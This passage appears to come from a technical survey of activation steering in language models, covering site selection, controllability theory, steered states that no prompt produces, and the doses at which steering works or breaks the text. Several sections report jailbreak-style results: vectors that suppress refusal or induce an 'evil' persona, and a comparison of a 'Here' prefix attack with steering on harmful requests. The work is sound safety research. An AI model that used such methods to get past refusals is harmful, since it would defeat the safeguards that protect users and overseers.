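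Choosing sites by a rule clearly helps. Random sites left three quarters of the error on the name task and gave worse MMLU scores than no steering. Which rule was used mattered less, and neither of Zhang's selectors was best on all three tasks. A greedy search that tested promising candidates in the real network did better than both but took more computation, so the linear predictions miss something that affects which sites work best. In these experiments, Zhang fitted and tested the interventions on the same prompts, with only eight questions per run for MMLU.

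### The pair's own direction against a fixed one

In these first tests, the direction at each site was the activation on the original prompt minus the activation on its corrupted partner. This direction contains part of the answer. Computing it for a new question requires a version of the prompt on which the model already behaves as desired, and with that version there is little need for steering. The practical alternative is to average these differences over training pairs, as ordinary difference-in-means steering does, and use the same direction for every new prompt.

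Zhang compared the two on new prompts using six measurements: relative error, side effects, reuse on new prompts, reversal, dose response and feedback. The last three test how the score responds to changes in strength. The reversal test subtracts the intervention on the original prompt, which should move the score toward the corrupted prompt's score. The dose-response test checks whether the score rises steadily as the strength increases. In the feedback test, a controller must bring the average score over a batch to several requested values. It measures that average, changes the overall strength in proportion to the error, and tries again, up to twelve times. This loop runs over repeated passes on the same prompts, not along the layers or the generated text.

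The table gives results for Coverage-Driver with at most eight attention heads. "Own pair" means the direction came from the test prompt and its partner. The counts for reversal and dose response are the number of runs, out of eight, that met Zhang's criteria. A dash marks a test that was not part of this series.

| Task | Direction | Relative error | Reversal | Dose response | Feedback targets hit |
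|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | Own pair | 0.19 | 8 | 5 | 46 of 48 |
| Humanities | Training mean | 1.01 | 0 | 5 | 8 of 48 |
| STEM | Own pair | 0.17 | 8 | 6 | 47 of 48 |
| STEM | Training mean | 1.03 | 0 | 4 | 7 of 48 |
| Sentiment | Own pair | 0.17 | 8 | – | – |
| Sentiment | Training mean | 0.75 | 0 | – | – |
| Refusal | Own pair | 0.80 | 0 | 8 | 21 of 40 |
| Refusal | Training mean | 0.80 | 0 | 8 | 21 of 40 |

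The sites and their relative strengths were the same in both rows of each task, so the large differences on MMLU come from the directions. The hit counts understate these differences, because six of the 48 humanities targets were already within the tolerance before any steering. Steering with the pair's own directions added 40 hits, and fixed directions added two. Top-k did nearly as well as Coverage-Driver, with 45 and 47 hits on the two parts of MMLU, while Driver-OMP had only 38 and 39.

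The way Zhang set up the MMLU task explains much of the failure. The steering has to raise the score of B for one question and D for another. Averaging these directions largely cancels the pushes toward different letters, and what remains favors whichever letters happened to dominate in the twelve training questions. The dose curves fit this explanation. With fixed directions on STEM, a stronger push steadily improved the average score in four runs and steadily worsened it in the other four. Steering on Nelwan and Wicaksono's yes/no questions similarly depended on knowing which word to push toward.

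Fixed directions did better on sentiment, where every push should go the same way. The task was to make GPT-2 small favor positive next words over negative ones. Interventions with fixed directions recovered 94% of the average change, though this varied widely between runs. The relative error was still 0.75, because pushes that were too strong on some prompts and too weak on others cancel out in the average but not in the error. In five of the 16 pairs, the two prompts were identical, so the pair's own direction was zero and no push was needed, but a fixed direction still applied one.

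The refusal task was to make Qwen3-1.7B favor words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", in reply to harmless instructions. The source of the direction made no difference on this task. The score rose steadily with intervention strength in every run, but at normal strength the interventions covered only about a fifth of the distance to the target.

### How far the sites transfer

Zhang also tested reuse on MMLU with the library of whole attention, MLP and residual-stream outputs. When Zhang kept the sites from Driver-OMP but refitted the strengths, the interventions recovered 99% of the average change on new questions in both subject areas. When Zhang kept the sites, strengths, directions and overall dose fixed after training, the interventions recovered only 2%. Zhang concludes that an intervention may not be reusable even when its sites are.

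The 99% recovery is weaker evidence for the choice of sites than it appears. The new fit kept the sites but replaced almost everything else, using the desired scores of the test questions and directions from their own pairs. Under the same conditions, random sites recovered 76% on humanities and 74% on STEM. They probably did this well because a third of the candidate sites are the complete residual stream after some layer. Adding the pair's full difference at such a site replaces the stream at that token with the one from the original prompt, and a random set of eight candidates includes at least one such site 97% of the time. The choice of sites still improved the results, but by much less than the drop from 99% to 2% suggests.

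The name task gives better evidence that sites transfer, because its candidate sites are single attention heads. Here Zhang chose sites using 64 pairs, then tested those sites on 64 new pairs, with directions taken from the new pairs. Recovery is 1 minus the average error relative to the desired score, so it can be negative.

| Selection | Strengths fitted anew | Strengths from training |
|---|---|---|
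| Driver-OMP | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Coverage-Driver | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Top-k | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Random sites | −0.67 | −0.65 |

The chosen heads also worked on new sentences, while random heads made results worse. Reusing the old intervention strengths kept much of the benefit, but most new pairs missed their desired score by more than 30%. Two heads, both in late layers and acting at the last token, appeared in 15 of 25 selections made with different random seeds and limits on the number of sites.

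Sites therefore seem to transfer when they are specific enough for the choice of site to matter. A direction transfers only to the extent that new prompts need the same change as the training prompts. The same direction can work on average for a general trait such as positive sentiment, but for a task such as picking the right letter, the controller also needs a rule that computes the direction from the prompt. As a next step, Zhang suggests learning such rules without access to the paired prompt.

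### Side effects and a single head

To measure side effects, Zhang compared the steered and unsteered predictions on 32 MMLU questions. The average KL divergence between them was 0.11 to 0.58 for the MMLU interventions, depending on the selector and subject, and 0.006 to 0.012 for the sentiment interventions. Only Driver-OMP on refusal met the limit of 0.001 on average, in four of eight runs.

The limit is strict. Luo and colleagues deliberately chose doses that changed predictions on neutral prompts by about 0.1, a hundred times the limit. The test is also odd for the MMLU interventions, because the 32 questions are the same kind that the interventions are meant to influence, and each push used a direction made from the question's own pair. In the repeated multiple-choice and refusal experiments, Zhang fitted the strengths without the terms that penalize side effects and limit energy. The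 results therefore show only that steering at a few sites can disturb other behavior if nothing in the fitting prevents it, not that it must. Zhang did not establish that any of the interventions met all three conditions together.

An appendix compares the eight-site interventions on refusal with steering at a single attention head in layer 15. The single head hit 10 of the 40 feedback targets, while eight heads chosen by Coverage-Driver hit 21. All 10 were already within the tolerance before steering, so steering the single head brought no new targets within it. Its side effects were also tiny, with an average KL of about 0.0000005. The comparison is little evidence about steering one layer against several, because one head supplies only a small part of what a layer adds to the stream. Zhang points out that the test is not a substitute for testing the usual steering of the whole residual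 stream.

A further experiment on the name task added heads to the intervention one at a time, starting with one of the two that the selectors had chosen most often. The average error relative to the desired score fell overall, from 0.59 with one head to 0.35 with seven, although adding the second head raised it to 0.70. With seven heads, 29 of the 64 prompts still had errors above 0.3.

### Power Steering: directions from the layers themselves

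Zhang's directions come from pairs of prompts. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) shows how to find directions without contrasting examples, using the way the layers respond to small pushes. Let Φ be the product of the Jacobians from a source layer to a later target layer on some prompt. Their method, Power Steering, looks for the unit vector v at the source layer that maximizes $\|\Phi v\|$, then for the best vector perpendicular to it, and so on. These are the top right singular vectors of Φ. A push along them moves the later state as far as possible for its energy, whereas Pasqualetti and colleagues studied the directions that require the most energy.

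The name comes from power iteration, which finds the top vector by starting from a random one and repeating

$$v \leftarrow \frac{\Phi^\top \Phi v}{\|\Phi^\top \Phi v\|}.$$

Suppose the layers stretch one direction by a factor of 3 and another by a factor of 1, and the random vector contains equal parts of both. Each repetition multiplies the ratio between the parts by 9, so after three repetitions it is 729 to 1. Automatic differentiation can compute these products without storing Φ. Ayyub and Strand find several vectors at once, using about as much compute as 15 forward passes per pair of layers. In a model with 40 layers, such as Qwen3-14B, scanning all 780 pairs for one prompt would take about as much compute as 11,700 forward passes. Such a scan can show where to intervene and in which direction.

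Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering on Qwen3-14B with Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition and with MELBO, which uses nonlinear optimization to search for a vector that strongly changes a later layer. They used seven of Anthropic's question sets about risky traits in advanced AI and measured first-token logits and a language model's judgment of generated answers. Power Steering and MELBO steered more strongly than the contrastive vectors and transferred better between question sets. Power Steering came close to MELBO on the logits and fell slightly behind on generated text, using a fraction of the compute. The local linear approximation therefore captures most of what the nonlinear search finds.

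A large singular value shows that the later layers are sensitive to a push, but not how the push will change the text. The calculation also doesn't determine the sign, since v and −v are stretched equally. Someone has to try the vectors and choose those that affect the intended trait, whereas the contrastive method gives one vector whose sign is already known. Part of Power Steering's advantage may come from having more candidates to choose from. Ayyub and Strand found useful vectors most easily on prompts where the model could respond in either of two ways. The transfer between question sets is further evidence that a fixed direction can work on new prompts if they require a similar change, as with Zhang's sentiment prompts but not the MMLU questions.

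## What steering can and cannot reach: results on controllability

When steering misses its target, the controller may have used the wrong places and directions, or the target may be outside the reachable set, where no choice of places and directions would work. For small pushes within one forward pass, the linear approximation shows which targets are reachable. This depends on how many independent directions the controller can use, so extra layers help only if they add new directions.

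### Free vectors and fixed directions

Suppose the controller may add any vector it likes at one layer m. To change the final state by z, it adds

$$u_m = \Phi_m^{-1} z,$$

which exists for every z if the Jacobians from layer m onward are all invertible. That layer alone can then produce every small change of the final state, and further layers add no reach. They can only lower the cost. With free vectors at every layer, the least energy is

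$$z^\top\left(\sum_k \Phi_k\Phi_k^\top\right)^{-1} z,$$

which is never more than the energy at layer m alone.

Steering at one layer would not be enough only if that layer or a later one completely removed changes in some direction, as with the disturbance that integral action cannot cancel. This is unlikely in a trained network.

Most steering methods restrict the controller to one fixed direction per layer. Each layer then contributes one vector, $\Phi_k v_k$, and K layers span at most K dimensions. For a randomly chosen change of the final state, the best approximation captures on average K/d of its squared length, which is 3% with all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. Under this restriction, steering another layer does expand the set of reachable changes, unless its vector is a linear combination of the others, but so would adding a second direction at the same layer.

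Suppose a push at layer 10 raises a truthfulness score by 2 and a politeness score by 1, while a push at layer 20 raises both by 1. Neither push alone can raise truthfulness without also raising politeness. Applying the first at strength 1 and the second at strength −1 raises truthfulness by 1 and leaves politeness unchanged. Controlling several scores independently takes at least as many steering directions as scores. Most steering experiments measure a single score, which one layer with a nonzero gain can control, so they don't need to steer at several layers to reach a target score.

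Even complete control of the final state would not give complete control of the prediction. GPT-2 XL turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257 logits, so the logits can vary in at most 1,600 independent ways. Each token's logit is the dot product of the normalized final state and that token's output vector. If one token's output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' output vectors, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and can never exceed the largest of them, so no steering at any layer can make it the single most probable token.

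### Large pushes and longer texts

A nonzero gain guarantees only that steering can make small changes to a score. For example, if the score responds to a steering strength w as tanh(w), the gain at w = 0 is 1, but no strength raises the score by 2 because the curve levels off at 1.

Free vectors keep their reach even for large pushes, at least in models with the update rule given at the start of the report. The Norm step limits the length of every stage's input. With the earlier tokens fixed, the layers after m can therefore add only a vector b(x) of limited length, at most B, to a state x at layer m. To end at z, the controller needs a state with x + b(x) = z, or

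$$x = z - b(x).$$

The right-hand side maps the ball of radius B around z continuously into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map has at least one fixed point, and steering to that point at layer m leads to z. The theorem doesn't show how to find the point or how much energy steering to it takes. The argument also doesn't cover steering along a fixed direction, which confines the steered state to a line.

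How much a small push achieves depends on the state it starts from. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, studied this in two toy networks with standard tools from control theory. A matrix $B$ describes how the hidden neurons respond to the network's input, and a matrix $C$ describes how the output responds to the hidden neurons. The controllability Gramian is $BB^\top$ and the observability Gramian is $C^\top C$. The square roots of the eigenvalues of their product, called Hankel singular values, rank internal directions by how strongly they carry changes from input to output.

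In a network with two inputs, six hidden neurons and two outputs, the two values were 0.198 and 0.003, so almost every small effect passed through a single direction. Moon then chose an input at which several neurons were nearly switched off and reports that the larger value fell to 0.060, though recalculating it from the published weights gives about 0.033. A large steering push could also move neurons into this flat, nearly switched-off region, and further steering would then have less effect.

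Moon varies the network's own input, not a steering vector, and leaves transformers to future work. In Moon's setting, the Hankel singular values equal the singular values of CB, the ordinary Jacobian from input to output. The equivalent for steering would be the singular values of $\Phi_k$, which Ayyub and Strand use to find directions.

The claim that one layer is enough also applies only to a single pass through the layers. Besides depth and generation, Amo Alonso and Pavone distinguish a token axis, along which attention passes information between positions, and an interaction axis, along which the model exchanges messages with the outside world. When the model generates later tokens, attention at each layer reads the earlier tokens' streams at that same layer. A push at layer 20 therefore changes what later tokens read from layer 20 onward, but not what they read at lower layers. Each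 token leaves a record of L × d numbers. Free vectors at all layers can set the whole record, but a free vector at one layer adds only d degrees of freedom.

Steering at many layers extends what steering can reach over a longer text, even where one layer is enough for the next token. This may be one reason the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained at all layers did better on long mathematical answers than any single vector. Long texts are also a problem for a constant vector because it applies the same push to every token, although each token has its own Jacobians and may need a different change.

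### Controllability through prompts

Early formal work on the controllability of language models treated the prompt, not an added vector, as the control input. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation as a system whose state is the last C tokens. In a simplified version, each round adds one token from the model and one from the user, and the two oldest tokens drop out. The last ℓ tokens are controllable if, from any starting context, the user can make them take any chosen values, including the tokens the model produces.

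They prove one necessary condition and one sufficient condition. The necessary condition is that, with the latest ℓ − 2 tokens fixed, varying the older tokens can still make the model give every possible reply. To prove this, they go back one round from the target, when the latest ℓ − 2 tokens must already have their final values. The model still has to supply one of the required tokens, and only the older tokens can make it do so.

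The sufficient condition is much stronger. It requires that, with all other tokens fixed, each choice of one particular older token leads to a different reply, and every reply comes from some choice. The user can then always find the token that forces the desired reply some rounds later. The proof uses a change of variables to turn the conversation into a line of delays, in which each chosen value moves up one place per round until all the targets are in position.

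Real models don't meet the sufficient condition, because replacing one old word often leaves the next token unchanged. Soatto and colleagues therefore move from sentences to meanings, defined as classes of equivalent sentences. They postulate that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings almost one-to-one, and conclude that a user can steer it to any meaning. They call this postulate the most fragile part of their analysis and say that testing it is not yet feasible. The postulate also concerns whole contexts, while the theorem needs the property for a single token with the others fixed. Their experiments tested whether models can judge complete sentences, not whether the models are controllable.

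### What a short prompt can do

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, proved a limit for a single self-attention layer. A user puts k prompt tokens, with vectors of length at most M, in front of a given text, and wants the layer to produce certain outputs at the text's tokens. Let $y_i^\perp$ be the part of the layer's output at token i, without the prompt, that is perpendicular to the desired output. The target is unreachable if, for any token i,

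$$\|y_i^\perp\| > k\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^a \sigma_v M}{g_i}.$$

Attention computes a weighted average, with weights proportional to positive scores. The term $g_i$ is the sum of token $i$'s scores for the text itself, $e^a$ is an upper limit on the score of a prompt token, and $\sigma_v$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector before averaging.

The proof compares the text's contribution with the prompt's. Let $D_i$ be the sum of all scores once the prompt is present. The text's contribution shrinks by the factor $g_i/D_i$, and the prompt adds a vector no longer than $k e^a\sigma_v M/D_i$. To reach the target, the prompt must cancel the perpendicular part of the text's contribution. Both contributions are divided by $D_i$, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves the stated limit. If the perpendicular part has length 3 and $\gamma_i = 0.5$, no prompt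 of five or fewer tokens can work, though a prompt of six might.

The theorem can only show that a target is unreachable, and it does not cover the residual stream or the MLP. It may also rule out very few targets in practice, because $e^a$ grows quickly and is already about 22,000 at $a = 10$.

Bhargava and colleagues also searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most probable continuation of a Wikipedia excerpt. The search succeeded more than 97% of the time on Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B when the target was the token that actually came next. It succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked highest. On Falcon-7B, it succeeded for 46% of targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking, and a few prompt tokens were sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely continuations into the most likely. These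 percentages are lower bounds, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. They also measure control over one token at a time, which is much less than a lasting change in behavior.

### GenCtrl: estimating reach from samples

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate the reachable set by sampling, without using anything about the model's internals. A user chooses a distribution of inputs, a distribution of starting prompts and a readout, such as the length of the answer. The method divides the readout into N bins, runs the model on m random inputs and records which bins it hits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the record contains every bin that comes up with probability p or more, provided that

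$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

All m samples miss a given bin of this kind with probability at most $(1-p)^m$, so the probability of missing at least one such bin is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, 180 samples are enough.

Controllability requires the same outcomes from different starting prompts. The method therefore repeats the sampling from k random starts and keeps only the bins that all of them reached. The aim is to find the bins that at least a share 1 − α of all starts can reach. To keep wrongly included bins below an error level ε with confidence $1 - \delta_C$, the second theorem asks for

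$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

starts. With α = 0.1 and ε and $\delta_C$ both 0.05, this means 57 starts and 10,260 conversations. The stated confidence that both steps succeed is then about 90%.

The second guarantee has two weaknesses. The formula for k does not account for outcomes rarer than p, which can also appear in the samples and count as reached. Cheng and colleagues state that the estimate leaves out no controllable bin, but a bin that exactly 90% of starts can reach has only a 0.25% chance of remaining after 57 intersections. A small estimated set can therefore result from a few unusual starting prompts.

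In the main experiment, three small models wrote stories with a requested formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the model received automatic feedback with the story's score and whether it was too formal or too informal. Without worked examples, none of the models covered the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. After feedback, the models often overshot the requested value instead of settling on it, much like a badly tuned controller acting across conversation turns.

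The ranking of the models changed with the task. When the models were asked for a certain average word length, the estimated controllable set covered 61% of the range for Gemma, 18% for SmolLM3 and 7% for Qwen. When they were asked for an even or an odd number, Qwen was fully controllable and Gemma was not. Within the Qwen family, larger models covered more of the formality range, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with the 0.33 expected from random answers.

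A model can have a large reachable set and still not follow requests. When Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for specific levels of color saturation, two of the generators produced images across the whole saturation range, but the images' saturation had almost no correlation with the level requested.

The guarantees hold only for the chosen inputs, readout and starting prompts. A bin that ordinary requests never hit may still be reachable with the kind of optimized prompt that Bhargava and colleagues searched for. The theorems also apply to activation steering, with steering strengths in place of requests, but these experiments tested only prompts. Running the method with one steered layer and then with several, at equal energy, would directly compare which bins each can reach.

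### Steered states that no prompt produces

There are only countably many prompts, and each puts the model in one state at a given layer and position. The possible vectors form a continuum, so adding one chosen at random would almost surely move the state to a point that no prompt produces. Difference-in-means vectors need a separate argument because they aren't random but come from the same model's responses to prompts.

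*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt produces the steered state without steering. The proof assumes that the network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, that its initial weights came from a continuous random distribution, and that training took a finite number of gradient steps. It also requires at least two prompts in each contrast set and some variety in their lengths and tokens. The probability of a match is zero for each prompt, and because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

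The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights almost surely miss. Mishra and colleagues therefore need only one set of weights for which the distance is not zero, and they construct one for each case. For example, suppose a model had a single weight θ, with natural state θ and steered state θ². The two states are equal only if θ is 0 or 1, which a random θ almost surely is not. An earlier theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues extends the argument from random weights to trained ones.

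One assumption of the proof is that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a contrast set. Taken literally, this excludes chat models, whose prompts all begin with the same marker. But the proof seems to need only a weaker assumption, so the conclusion probably still holds for them.

An engineer can make a steered state match a natural one by using the difference between two natural states as the steering vector. Zhang did this in interventions that added a pair's own full difference to the residual stream. Mishra and colleagues prove that if the same vector is also applied to the next token, the steered and natural states almost surely differ again at that token.

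They also searched for prompts that reproduce steered states in three models with up to about a billion parameters, using one vector that suppresses refusals and another that induces an "evil" persona. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position and compares the resulting state with the target state. It recovered the original prompt from unsteered states every time, but with steered states it failed at the first token. Because the search assumes a prompt of the same length, they also tested longer prompts that began with up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B began to comply, but its states were farther from the steered ones than they were without examples.

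### How much an exact mismatch matters

The theorem rules out exact equality between a steered state and any state that a prompt produces. The same reasoning applies to a random push one billionth of the usual length, so the theorem doesn't show that steering takes the model far from its normal operation. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered states are to natural ones for future work, but their search suggests that the two can be close. When they replaced each steered state with the nearest natural one, they usually recovered the original prompt, which produced the ordinary, unsteered answer. So even a state near a natural one can lead to very different behavior.

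The theorem also assumes exact real numbers. A state of Llama-3.2-1B consists of 2,048 numbers, so at 16 bits each there are at most 2^32,768 different states. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible 2,000-token prompts than states. Counting prompts therefore no longer rules out a matching prompt for a steered state, though it doesn't show that any particular steered state has one. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover rounded numbers, though their search also failed on a model with 4-bit weights.

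Different internal states can still produce the same behavior. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack that forces the answer to begin with the word "Here". The table gives the percentage of 572 harmful requests that each model complied with, judged by matching phrases in the answers. The hardened model was trained to resist adversarial changes to its activations.

| Model | No attack | "Here" | Steering |
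|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, hardened | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

On the first three models, text alone achieved much of what steering did. On the hardened model, steering succeeded where the text attack failed, though another prompt might have worked. Steering a model into giving harmful answers is therefore weak evidence that a user without access to its activations could get those answers.

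Steering puts the model in states that it never reaches in ordinary use, so tests of the unsteered model don't cover them, however many prompts they include. The data used to build the controller doesn't cover them either, because engineers fit probes, average activations and usually compute Jacobians on natural states. The steered model therefore needs its own tests at the strengths the engineer intends to use, including measurements of side effects on unrelated prompts.

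## Where steering fails: large doses and resistant behaviors

If the gain is nonzero, a small push can slightly change a score, but changing what a model writes usually takes a large one. Pushing further in a fixed direction has less and less effect, and the text can become incoherent before the intended behavior appears. Some behaviors and prompts also resist doses that work well on others.

### A push works by turning the residual stream

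Because of the Norm step, a push changes what the next stage reads only if it changes the direction of the residual stream. If the push is at right angles to the stream, the two are the short sides of a right triangle, and the steered stream is the long side. With s for the length of the push divided by the length of the stream, the stream turns by an angle φ, and its alignment with the push (the cosine of the angle between them) is

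$$\cos\theta = \sin\varphi = \frac{s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}, \qquad \tan\varphi = s.$$

For a stream of length 100, this gives:

| Length of push | 10 | 50 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 6° | 27° | 45° | 72° | 84° |
| Alignment with push | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

The first 100 units of push turn the stream by 45 degrees, and the next 200 add only 27. No push in this direction can turn it by more than 90 degrees. As the push grows, the stream points in nearly the same direction for every prompt, so the later layers can no longer process different prompts differently.

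*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) tested this geometry on single MLP neurons, each of which adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream. In six models, the measured alignment matched the formula to about two decimal places.

The length of the steered stream still has some effect. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models. Probes given only the direction of the state did about as well as probes given the whole state, while probes given only its length were close to chance. But when they turned the stream to an alignment of 0.7 and made it 20% longer, perplexity was about 1.8 times lower than at the original length, with little change in the steered trait. They suggest that a longer vector has more room for other information. However, the Norm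 step removes the extra length before the next stage, so the benefit may instead come from later layers' additions, which turn a long stream less than a short one.

Rotation also fails to explain a result in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which scaled its pushes to the length of the stream. In a model with two billion parameters, the text broke down when the pushes were applied at layer 24. The paper attributes this to the stream's length, which was about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22, making the pushes 2.5 times as long. Because the pushes grew in proportion to the stream, they turned it by about the same angle at both layers. The text may have broken down partly because few layers remain after layer 24.

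### The window of usable doses

Liu calls the alignment at which a behavior changes the trigger, and the alignment at which the text collapses into repetition or scrambled words the ceiling. Coherent control is possible exactly when

$$\cos\theta_{\text{trigger}} < \cos\theta_{\text{ceiling}}.$$

The table gives typical values and the push each requires if the stream has length 100.

| Event | Alignment | Length of push |
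|---|---|---|
| Switch of language or arithmetic operation | 0.30 | 31 |
| Change in refusal | 0.45 | 50 |
| Answers locked into a fixed template | 0.60 | 75 |
| Collapse, typical of seven models | 0.83 | 150 |
| Collapse, Gemma-3-4B | 0.30 | 31 |

Steering one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply when prompted to add. The switch begins at an alignment of about 0.3 and the output starts to collapse at about 0.75, which leaves a wide usable range. In Gemma-3-4B, the text collapses before reaching the alignment needed to change refusal, so there is no usable range. Almost all of the length of Gemma's residual stream lies in a single dimension, so a push that is short compared with the whole stream can be long compared with the part that carries the information.

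Liu admits that the inequality is close to a definition of coherent control. It becomes a testable theory only if one can predict the two limits before steering. Liu predicted the ceiling from the model's weights, a run on ordinary text and a correction for the model family, and estimated the trigger from the type of behavior. Liu fixed all predictions in advance and tested them on 15 new neurons in five models. The ceiling predictions were off by 0.14 on average, or by about 0.07 for neurons outside the last fifth of the layers. Liu correctly predicted whether the window was open or closed for 11 of the 15 neurons, but predicting "open" every time would have been right for 10.

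A small error in the ceiling also means a large error in the collapse dose, because the alignment changes slowly at high doses. For a stream of length 100 and a ceiling of 0.83, an error of 0.14 in either direction gives collapse doses from about 95 to 400, and an error of 0.07 gives doses from about 120 to 210. The theory gives a useful starting range, but an engineer still has to find the safe dose by trial.

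Two of the four wrong predictions were for neurons in the last tenth of the layers in Qwen models, where no dose that kept the output coherent changed the behavior. Liu suggests that too few layers remained to carry the change forward. Under the test's rules, such a neuron counts as having a closed window rather than as evidence against the law, which makes the law harder to refute.

The small-signal calculation can also miss a direction that works. In a group of 61 neurons, the one that switches addition to multiplication had the smallest first-order effect on the next token, and its effect on the text appears only after about eight tokens. The first-order calculation misses this later effect, just as the car's linearized model misses its ability to move sideways. On Qwen2.5-3B, the 20 neurons with the highest gradient scores included none of four known to control refusal. Using gain to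 choose where to steer therefore works only if the gain measures the behavior at the right point in the text.

A simple score can also overstate a change in behavior. Steering one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B ended refusals on 62% of 24 harmful requests and kept the text coherent, but none of the answers contained usable instructions. These results all concern single-neuron directions. Liu expects the law to hold for ordinary steering vectors but leaves that test to future work.

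### Why a trait rises and then falls

Even without any curvature in the layers, a larger coefficient can make a desired word less likely. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves this for a simplified model in which steering changes each token's logit at a constant rate. If token z starts with probability $p_z$ and its logit rises by $m_z$ per unit of α, then

$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{p_z e^{\alpha m_z}}{\sum_j p_j e^{\alpha m_j}}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_z(\alpha) = m_z - \bar{m}(\alpha),$$

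where $\bar{m}(\alpha)$ is the average rate over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its rate is above this average. But steering shifts probability to tokens with high rates, which raises the average, and sooner or later it overtakes every token except the one with the highest rate.

Suppose the next word can be "fine", "good" or "wonderful", and a push toward positive sentiment raises their logits by 0, 2 and 3 per unit of strength.

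| Coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | 90% | 51% | 9% | 0% |
| "good" | 9% | 38% | 50% | 14% |
| "wonderful" | 1% | 11% | 41% | 86% |

At a coefficient of 2, the model outputs both positive words. At 4, it outputs "wonderful" most of the time, and at higher values it outputs little else. The paper proves that unrelated words peak in probability at lower coefficients than words that belong to the target, which leaves a range where steering favors the target and the text still varies. Experiments on eleven language models support the predicted pattern. Each peak depends on the starting probabilities, which depend on the prompt, so there is reason to adjust the steering strength for each prompt.

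In this theory, the combined probability of the target words keeps rising as the steering coefficient grows, but in generated text the trait eventually fades. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B by adding difference-in-means vectors at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. Trait scores typically rose to a peak at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The theory and the results probably differ because the judge scores whole answers, and a string of repeated words doesn't express a trait convincingly.

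### Behaviors that resist a fixed vector

Bas and Novak compared steering with telling the same model which role to play. The table gives average trait scores for four of their five types of behavior.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
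| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth type, style and format, varied widely. Steering reliably produced double spacing but often did worse than prompting at writing in capitals. Across all types, steering had an average coherence of 49, compared with about 88 for prompting, so even steering toward personality traits made the text much less coherent. The ranking of the types is also uncertain, because stock characters and style peaked above personality traits in the experiment that varied the coefficient. Public figures came last in both rankings.

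Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply knowledge. Answering as Marie Curie requires different facts for different questions, and a constant vector adds the same thing every time. This resembles the multiple-choice task in Zhang's sparse-control experiments, where averaging the directions cancelled the pushes toward different letters. But Bas and Novak steered every behavior at layer 15, and *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the most effective layers vary by concept, so some behaviors that steering failed to produce at layer 15 might be possible at another layer.

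Bas and Novak found practically no correlation (r = −0.045) between how well steering worked, as measured by the trait score, and how far apart examples with and without the trait were. However, they describe this separation as a distance between activations in one place and as a difference in trait scores between the two sets of examples in another, so it's unclear which measure they tested.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that datasets are easier to steer when their activations are better separated and when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions. A large average difference is weak evidence of this agreement, because a few extreme pairs can produce it. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict TopoSteer, which favors layers with widely scattered differences, because TopoSteer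 compares layers for one behavior, while Braun and colleagues compare datasets. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with known feature directions, measures of alignment and separation correlated strongly with how closely the recovered vector matched the true one.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

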